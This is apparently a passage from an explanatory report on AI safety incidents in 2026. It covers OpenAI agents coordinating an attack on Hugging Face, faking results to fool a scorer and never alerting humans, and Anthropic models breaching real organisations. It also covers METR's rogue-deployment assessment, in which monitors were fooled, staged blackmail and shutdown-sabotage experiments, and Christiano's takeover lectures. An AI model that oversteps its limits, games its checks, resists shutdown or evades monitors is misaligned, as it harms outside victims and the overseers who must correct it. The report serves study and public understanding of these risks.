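Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but think that most were at Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer. They had AI systems classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. Nearly all showed some interest in the scorer, 66 wanted login details or computing resources that would be useful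 more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

The investigators' explanation fits the circumstances better than OpenAI's. The agents could already calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. But the 60 and 30 per cent figures are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also think the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might read another's transcript to learn how the scorer had judged it. Many agents did not clearly know how the attack would help and joined it hoping to find something useful.

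GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential information from their report, though they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted there. Their findings about the number of agents and the order of events are much firmer than those about motive.

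The agents' reasoning shows that many knew they were doing something they should not. One wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

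In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents also faked actions or results to fool the automatic scorer. All of these fakes were apparently small tests. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, although some agents gave harmful files innocent descriptions when uploading them to Hugging Face. The investigators warn that successful deception would be hard to find in the transcripts.

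### Rehearsal for a takeover, or a badly run test

*'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a human did it. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was not a loss of control, because OpenAI could end it with bearable effort and losses. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, it comes close to a mere "deviation", though Hugging Face might rate it as more severe.

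The incident still resembles a small AI takeover. It matches three of the four claims in the argument for expecting one: the agents pursued something nobody intended, OpenAI failed to notice in time, and it had restarted the test after a serious warning. It doesn't match the fourth claim, that AI systems can overpower people, because Hugging Face was able to shut the agents out. The agents also cooperated without any plan from their developers. Overseers often hope that one AI system will report another, but none of these agents did.

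The other reading is that OpenAI set impossible tasks, told an unusually persistent model to solve them, switched off the safeguards and left a gap in its containment. OpenAI describes "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's early experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The choice of victim also mattered, since Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code as part of its business and so offers attackers more openings than most companies do, an observation Willison (2026) passes on.

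But OpenAI's own findings make "outlier" hard to accept. When it reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that it had sometimes rewarded them for this. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got hold of the original, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI also admits that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. The tendencies behind the attack were therefore not rare, though the combination that led to it may have been. METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause, The Decoder reports. OpenAI has begun the tracing. Wijk and colleagues did not examine either question, nor whether the agents would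 have done worse things in other circumstances.

The incident also partly tests instrumental convergence. As Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, the agents sought computing resources, login details and administrator rights because these would help with almost any plan. But they did not put their own survival first, and some accepted what one message called "permadeath" so that other agents could learn something. The theory would predict this if an agent cared about the group's success or thought its own run had already failed, but it also means the agents' ambitions did not extend far beyond the test. The main coordinator on the message board seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the search there turned up no link to its task.

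The flaws in the test therefore explain how the agents got the opportunity and why they looked for it, but not why hundreds carried on even though many could see that they had left their task behind. OpenAI can repair the test in weeks, but it has to change what its training rewards to change how the models respond to such an opportunity. Nobody outside the company has yet checked whether it has succeeded.

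### Incidents at other organisations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model attacked three real organisations in tests that went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

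Anthropic's models could reach real organisations because people had misconfigured the tests. How much the models are to blame depends on what they could tell about their targets. A model that mistakes a real company for part of a hacking exercise is doing what its testers asked, but to the wrong target. If it realises the company is real and continues, it has made the same kind of choice as OpenAI's agents. The harm to the victim is the same in both cases, but better test design would be enough to prevent the first and not the second.

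The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 test runs in which agents had access to the live internet. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent). The agents did not have to escape from anything to reach outside systems, because the tests gave them a live connection. This rate is more useful than a description of one dramatic attack because it takes into account the runs in which AISI recorded no such actions. But the sample is small and covers only agents doing hacking tests, so it is weak evidence about agents that book flights or write reports.

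Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as evidence that other companies' agents, not just one OpenAI model, have improvised message boards. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said AISI's case and one at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, were separate incidents.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed how likely such events were. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. It asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

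METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

To judge motive, METR collected incidents from sources including public reports, private reports from the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its limits and how much it had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. "Motive" in its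 main finding therefore means something like an agent's aim of passing a test, which could lead it to set up an unauthorised group of agents.

METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, all of which an agent needs to stay hidden. METR also tested the companies' defences. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the plot almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's private notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to do the same undetected.

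The July incident partly supports this. The agents wrote down everything they did, and OpenAI says one of its automatic reviewers would have flagged most of their dangerous actions if it had been switched on. Once OpenAI's staff began to investigate seriously, they linked the agents to Hugging Face in about a day. But METR's reassurance applies to a company that is actively looking. In June, OpenAI's responders had looked, seen agents using an improvised message board, and let the test continue.

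A lasting rogue deployment would have to operate without the company that started it. Its agents would need a copy of the model, computers that the company could not switch off, and a way to pay for or steal both. They would also have to hide all this from people searching for them, or defend it against those people. The July agents depended on OpenAI for all their computing time, and most of the attack ended when their runs did.

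Wijk and colleagues found signs that a later set of agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found tools and secret keys that the earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator rights. This did not require any single agent to keep running, so a company that wants to end such activity must find what the agents have left in its systems as well as stop the agents.

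### Staged experiments

METR says it gave little weight to another much-discussed kind of evidence, experiments in which researchers build a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had models run the email of a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and models from several developers often tried to blackmail him. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a series of maths problems. Critics object that such set-ups prompt the result. The blackmail experiment deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position. In the shutdown experiment, the model had instructions to finish the problems, and two researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that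 the resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that shutdown took priority. Models may also recognise that a situation is staged. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it thought it was being tested. Tests may therefore make a model look better than it is, though whatever leads a model to blackmail may also lead it to say the situation is real. These experiments show what a model can be led to do, but give little idea of how often it would do so unprompted. The July agents were also being tested, but nobody had planned the attack as part of the test, and the agents' instructions went against it.

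## Paul Christiano's November 2026 lectures on AI takeover

In July 2026, OpenAI regained control of its agents once its staff realized they had lost it. Paul Christiano thinks that if much more capable systems failed in the same way, people might never regain control. He gave his reasons in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, and a few days later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

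Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. From 2024 to 2026 he led safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit looking for a theoretical way to align AI systems in case today's methods fail completely. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He is not an employee of the company and gave the lectures as a private individual.

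Christiano began by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon afterwards, if humanity could not keep its environment habitable. But he would count a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived. He makes a weaker claim about extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but unlike them he gives a time frame.

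### From high scores to a takeover

The first lecture was about why programs written to do what people want might end up in conflict with them. Christiano started from reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents to earn as high a score as possible. He had explained why developers would rely on it more and more in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk at a research workshop. The less people understand a job, the more sensible it seems to let the AI act and then score the result. Developers would then be like someone who breeds an organism for its performance without looking at how it makes decisions.

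Developers do train agents this way, but the idea that the agents come to want high scores is an interpretation, because a model can earn high scores in training for many reasons. The July agents' behavior fits this interpretation fairly well, since they spent days trying to get past a scorer that did not exist. But some of them gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do.

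Christiano next argues that models that pursue high scores will cheat to get them. In 2023 he listed possible ways of cheating, from mild to extreme. A model might flatter or deceive the people who judge it. It might write code that makes their tests malfunction, or create false logs to hide its errors. It might take over a server so that nobody can find out later what went wrong. At the extreme, all AI systems together might disempower humanity, after which no human could lower their scores.

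All but the last of these now have rough counterparts in real events. Chatbots flatter their users. The July agents tampered with their tasks and transcripts, and agents later took over part of OpenAI's research systems. The server example is the weakest match because Christiano imagined a system that aimed to hide its errors from people, and investigators found very little reasoning about doing so among the July agents.

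Developers can respond by giving a low score to any cheating they catch. Christiano argues that models sometimes react by cheating more cleverly. Suppose a model cheats on 100 training tasks and the graders catch it 90 times. Training then weakens whatever the model did in those 90 cases. But the other ten cheats earned full marks, so training strengthens whatever made them different, which may be better concealment. A model could also avoid every penalty by working honestly. In 2023 Christiano said it was very unclear whether training would produce honest work or cleverer cheating. He now says that some models have learned to cheat more cleverly, but this doesn't show how often penalties backfire.

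He also uses the July incident here. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he told his audience that an "avalanche" of activity began when the agents realised that evaluators would penalise them for cheating. This is good evidence that an agent may try to defeat a check it expects, but weaker evidence about the effects of penalties in training, because OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing systems that were off limits.

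A listener in 2023 asked why an AI would keep trying more and more dangerous things. Christiano answered that it probably wouldn't, because falsifying a log is a mistake even from the AI's point of view if people will eventually discover and punish it. He guessed that models would make some such mistakes, realise that people were responding with stricter checks, and then either stop misbehaving or misbehave only when they were unlikely to be caught. On this account, the visible incidents of 2026 come from the period when models are still making these mistakes. If the number of incidents later fell, it would be hard to tell which of the two changes had happened.

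### People as obstacles

After describing agents that work against the software grading them, Christiano turns to the people behind that software, who can correct a score, restore a server or end a run. El Diario de Sonora reports that he said AI systems might come to see humans as the biggest obstacle and look for ways to reduce human interference. Such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or to depend on tools the systems had already hacked.

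Christiano is mostly extrapolating here. By his own account, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Other incidents show faint signs of agents treating humans as obstacles. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. They made some of their edits from an account whose name matched that of one of the wiki's administrators except for a single Cyrillic letter. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. These agents deceived people to get past a particular hurdle, and nothing in Moody's description suggests that they wanted to weaken human oversight in general.

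In the last step of Christiano's argument, an AI swarm that controls its own grading expands its power. It could lose control of the grading if someone at the company notices, so it has a reason to take over the company. Outsiders could then intervene, which gives it a reason to spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Christiano thinks this could escalate until people no longer have power over anything important. He considers it reasonably likely that people would irreversibly lose control if a failure like July's occurred with the AI systems of 2028.

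Nobody has observed this step, and even sympathetic readers think many people stop following his argument here. Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with much of the argument, calls the step a key crux in his newsletter, thezvi, and lists several ways such an incident could end better. The AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control. It might decide that the risk was too great, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible or too expensive to repair.

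The main coordinator of the July agents seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face, which lends some support to the first of these possibilities. A score in a single test is a small goal that an agent can reach and then stop pursuing. For the snowball to start, an AI would have to care about keeping its score for a long time, or about something larger it learned to want in training. Christiano expects longer and broader training tasks to produce worse failures. BetaKit (2026) quotes him as saying that, with very powerful systems and a wider range of tasks, "you might see irreversible harms". That is plausible, since an agent that runs a business for a year needs goals that last a year. But it is a prediction about future training, and the evidence from July comes from agents that worked for a few days.

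### Billions of fast agents

An AI system that wanted to take over would also need the ability to do so. In the second lecture, Christiano projected the progress since 2018 forward another four years. According to BetaKit, he concluded that billions of AI systems could exist by then, each better than the most able people at any task, much faster at thinking, and relentless in pursuing its goals. He accepts that the current pace can't last forever but sees no evidence that it will slow within those four years.

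It could happen sooner if AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Christiano had described the mechanism in September in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Once AI does all the research, every improvement in training methods also improves the AI researchers and increases the number that a company can run, so the next improvement comes faster. But new ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computer chips, which better researchers can't immediately supply. If this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome both limits, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He called the evidence on this very uncertain, and thought full automation could be several months to several years away.

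By November he was more worried. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two of his reasons. The first was a Center for AI Safety test of jobs that would take a freelance worker about ten hours. AI systems did less than 2 per cent of these acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40 per cent. The second was mathematics, where he said AI had brought more progress in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He had put the chance of a sustained acceleration of AI progress at about half and now puts it at around two thirds, although he has low confidence in the data.

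The freelance test is closer to ordinary work than most AI tests, but a rise from 2 to 40 per cent can exaggerate the underlying change. If many of the earlier attempts fell just short of what a client would accept, a moderate improvement would make many of them succeed. A ten-hour job is also much shorter than a research project that takes months.

The comparison with mathematics depends on how similar AI research is to it. A mathematician needs little equipment, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. To test a new training method, an AI researcher may have to train a large model with it. Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. He replies that it also attracts much more money and effort, because automating AI research is a major goal of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

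### How AI systems could win

Christiano says such systems would have an advantage in breaking into computers, manipulating people and politics, inventing new weapons, and taking over robots and other physical infrastructure. The evidence for these varies a great deal. Agents have already hacked real companies without anyone asking them to. They have also deceived individual people, but that is much easier than swaying a government. The claims about new weapons and captured robots are about systems that don't exist yet.

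In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano responded to the common objection that an AI which has only ever worked inside a data centre would be clumsy in the real world. He argued that it could still have the abilities it needed to defeat people, because a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. It could also get people to act on its behalf, so it would not need its own robots at the start, which makes persuasion more important to the scenario than robotics.

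This differs from Christiano's view in 2023, when he thought a takeover would most likely come after AI systems were already running factories and data centres, writing most code and doing most of the work of law enforcement. People would have handed over the physical means of control before anything went wrong. The danger was that many systems trained in similar ways would turn against people at the same time, including the systems meant to monitor the others. He also said that people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system that existed then had turned on them at once.

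The near-term scenario has no such long handover. A swarm that started inside one company in 2027 would have to acquire most of its power itself, against people who still ran nearly everything. To succeed, it would need to be far more capable than the systems in the 2023 story. The warning about the next year therefore depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, which the older story doesn't require.

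### Why people might fail to shut it down

BetaKit reports several reasons why Christiano thinks switching the systems off could fail. Many people would have to agree to it, and an AI that was good at manipulation could keep them from agreeing. Anyone who gave up AI would also be at a disadvantage against companies and countries that kept using it. A government might hesitate to disable systems that its army and economy relied on if its rivals kept theirs.

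Theft would make matters worse, and Christiano doubts that AI companies are secure enough to prevent it. If a company built a dangerous model and delayed its release, someone might steal the model or the techniques behind it. Switching off the company's own copy would then not remove the danger, and the company would be under pressure to continue in case the thief got ahead.

The July incident shows on a small scale how hard it can be to find everything. OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the research model for six days, although it ran on the company's own computers and nobody was resisting them in an organised way. But the incident also shows that shutdown is easy when the agents depend on one company for computing time, which fits METR's earlier conclusion about rogue deployments. Christiano's argument applies only to systems that have already spread, or that have enough human supporters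 to prevent a decision to shut them down.

### What his numbers refer to

Christiano has no mathematical model for calculating the risk and no similar past events to compare it with. He told his audience that any figure is someone's subjective opinion. He has given several figures, in answer to different questions.

| Chance | Of what | On what condition | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something like a coin flip | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | No date given |
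| About one in three | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | No slowdown | One year |
| Nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent | AI takeover | None (his overall estimate) | One year |
| Significantly more than 10 per cent | AI takeover | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | One year |

The coin flip comes from the first lecture and the other figures from the interview. Christiano hopes the real risk is well below a coin flip because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest possible path, but he still calls it "exceptionally high", assuming realistic government responses. His overall one-year estimate has risen from 4 per cent in September.

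The one-in-three figure is about what AI will be able to do. A system that could overthrow a government might not try to, or its developers might keep it under control. If only a system of that strength could take over, then a takeover within a year can't be more likely than one in three, even at full speed. A full-speed takeover risk of 15 per cent would then mean that such a system, if it arrived, would take over within the year in about 45 per cent of cases (0.15 ÷ 0.33). So the one-year figures depend on two assumptions, that superintelligence may come very soon and that developers would have a nearly even chance of losing control of it almost at once. A reader who accepts the first assumption but gives developers a 90 per cent chance of keeping control would get a takeover risk of about 3 per cent.

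Some press reports mixed up the figures. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the coin flip as the odds for the next year or so, several times Christiano's own estimate for that period.

### Remedies

Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial. The most direct is to build better graders, human or automated, that score a model's work more accurately and leave fewer ways to cheat. He told Patel that this, together with repairing known cases of reward hacking, will help for the next few generations of models. Better grading addresses the cause he identifies, because a model won't learn to cheat from training that never rewards cheating.

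Graders have to understand the work they grade, and Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow. He says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, his own invention, is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. Developers would then need AI systems to grade other AI systems, and would have to know that those graders were honest.

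Oversight by other models has the same weakness. In one version, a less capable model that developers trust watches a more capable one that they don't. In another, a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports Christiano's view that nobody has yet shown that either method can effectively control advanced systems. There is some evidence that monitoring works on current models, as one of OpenAI's automatic reviewers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in July if it had been on. But the July agents wrote their plans out openly. A model that could plan without writing anything down, or that had learned which phrases trigger an alarm, would leave a monitor much less evidence. No agent in July reported the others either, so using more AI systems does not by itself improve oversight.

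A listener at the 2023 talk suggested building AI that stays unsure of what people want and treats each score only as evidence of what they want. Such a system would have no reason to falsify a score, since it would learn nothing from a false one. Christiano was interested but thought the outcome would depend on the system's initial assumptions and on how it interpreted the evidence. If developers got those wrong, the system could become confident about the wrong goal.

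In the interview, he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The overall odds could still be better than even. Three independent methods with a 40 per cent chance each would give a 78 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³). But if all three would fail for the same reason, for instance because the AI can deceive anyone who checks it, the chance stays at 40 per cent. Christiano puts the chance that his own centre's research succeeds closer to 10 than to 50 per cent.

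The researcher behind Resolution, a new alignment non-profit, reached a similar view in an interview with Reed (2026). He thinks the leading companies' plans, which are broadly alike, could work in combination, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human intelligence, after which methods that used to work might fail.

The remaining hope is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves during an intelligence explosion. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems working as automated researchers reduced ten alignment failures. This is meaningful evidence that AI can contribute to alignment research. Current systems made useful progress on parts of the problem, even though Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust.

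The study shows much less about superintelligence. To reduce a failure, researchers must know that it exists and be able to measure it. A superintelligence might have flaws that nobody has thought to look for, or hide those that people do look for. People would also have to judge whether a proposed solution was right, which gets harder as the system they want to align becomes smarter than they are. Even a rare failure can matter at the scale Christiano describes. If one agent in a million seriously misbehaved, a billion agents would include a thousand that did, more than the roughly 700 agents involved in the July attack.

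Christiano concludes that people may need to slow or stop AI development on its current path. He told Patel that the companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

### Criticism and changes of mind

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who doubts that larger language models will learn to plan, told Business Insider before the lectures that he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. He accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Antena 3 contrasts this with Christiano's warning, but the two disagree less than it seems, because Christiano predicts a takeover and leaves open whether people would survive it. Marcus's view conflicts more sharply with Christiano's remark that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most of his audience will die. That would make it more likely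 to kill them than cancer or heart disease. This claim is much stronger than a 10 per cent risk of takeover in the next year, and to support it Christiano would also need a high risk over later years.

Moody objects to the language of such warnings. He argues that calling agents "rogue" treats software as if it were human, which makes for good headlines but hides important issues. Christiano uses this kind of language when he compares AI to a second species that is more numerous and more intelligent than humanity, but most of his argument doesn't depend on it. Instead of saying that a model wants high scores, he could say that training has strengthened whatever behaviour produces them, including behaviour that defeats the checks. The snowball is harder to restate, since it requires the systems to keep protecting their position in situations they never encountered in training.

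Christiano has changed his mind most about when the danger will come. Patel's 2023 interview with him, *Paul Christiano*, gave his forecasts for advanced AI as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, and described them as relatively modest. Those forecasts may refer to a different level of AI from the one he has in mind today, so they can be compared only roughly with his new forecast of one in three within a year. He now says that underestimating the speed of progress was his most obvious mistake. A critic could take this as a reason to distrust his new forecast too, although his earlier underestimate doesn't show that he is now overestimating the speed.

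He also said in 2023 that if the problems he described were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. Evidence of cheating and of attacks on graders has since appeared, so that prediction has held up well for the early part of his route. On the later part, he said the events of the past three to six months were roughly what people might see shortly before something very bad happened. But people would have seen much the same events so far if agents were going to keep cheating and never try to take power.

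Other critics question his role more than his argument. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though it thought stopping there would be cynical. Wilkins finds it odd that someone who expects a catastrophe sits on the board of a company that may cause it. Christiano had answered this in September, when he wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He added that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders cannot yet verify part of his own case. He says that three METR researchers spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and came to a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but they could not publish the data.

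## METR's study of how far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on the private data Christiano mentioned. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the speedup comes from using AI to do AI research.

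The pace of AI progress matters for control because testing, repairs and legislation all take time. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model and correct the faults it finds. If progress is twice as fast as before, the company's newest model will by then be ahead of the tested one by what used to be six months of progress. The "one try" argument of Yudkowsky and Soares also depends on how much changes between the last safe test and the first dangerous situation, and faster progress means more changes unless developers test more often. METR is particularly worried that AI could speed up AI development so much that extreme and risky abilities appear suddenly. A single doubling of the pace would not do that, since companies and governments could adapt to it, but they would find it much harder to adapt to a pace that kept rising.

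### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training runs and computing power, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

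METR did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so its estimate relies on scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis. They probably knew the subject better than anyone else, but their role makes the study less independent than an audit based on the auditor's own measurements.

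### How much faster the models improve

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines the results of many benchmarks to put models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark works poorly over several years because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly every question correctly.

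Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall estimate of about two also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure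 were closer to 1.3 or 3, and some of its team disagreed with the estimate.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the start date chosen for the faster trend. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated an acceleration of 1.86 times if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends mostly on one large jump in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which might be the result of a lucky discovery that would not recur.

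METR had better data for deciding whether the change was lasting or a single jump, because it could include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Those models make a lasting change look more plausible. Including them also explains why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in its technical document for the model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

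Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look bigger. If its growth before October 2025 was 20 per cent below normal, the acceleration over the normal rate is only about 1.5 times (1.9 × 0.8). When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first reason would support a figure below 1.9, while the second would mean that benchmarks are a poor way to compare Anthropic with its rivals.

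All these figures refer to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, so models may well improve fastest on them. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. This limits what the study implies about a takeover, because a system trying to seize power would need strategic judgement and stealth, the abilities METR had found weak in its Frontier Risk Report in May. But METR also mentions evidence that models' real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than their scores on the index.

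### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, about 80 percentage points of that 100 per cent increase come from AI, and without it the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Such growth would be the most obvious explanation other than AI, since more computing power usually produces better models, but several others remain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

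New methods can also speed up AI progress without AI doing any of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But developers had reasoning models well before October 2025, so these models are a better explanation for the acceleration Epoch found than for the later one at Anthropic.

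Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

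In May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and the wording of its questions, and because people generally find it hard to judge their own productivity. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR experiment that illustrates the last problem. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent more productive. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

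Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. In a ten-week project, staff might spend five weeks working and five waiting for experiments to run. If the staff became 12 times as fast, the project would still take about 5.4 weeks, a speedup of only about 1.8 times.

Some of the benefit comes from testing more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The value of this depends on how good the extra ideas are.

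### How much of the research AI does by itself

METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early hints that AI might soon make such contributions.

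Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. Amodei uses the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and by that standard it is under way. The Indian Express uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, which nobody has yet shown. While people direct the research, their time and attention limit how much AI can add, and they have many chances to notice that something is wrong. If a company replaced them with AI, it would remove that limit and lose those chances to notice problems.

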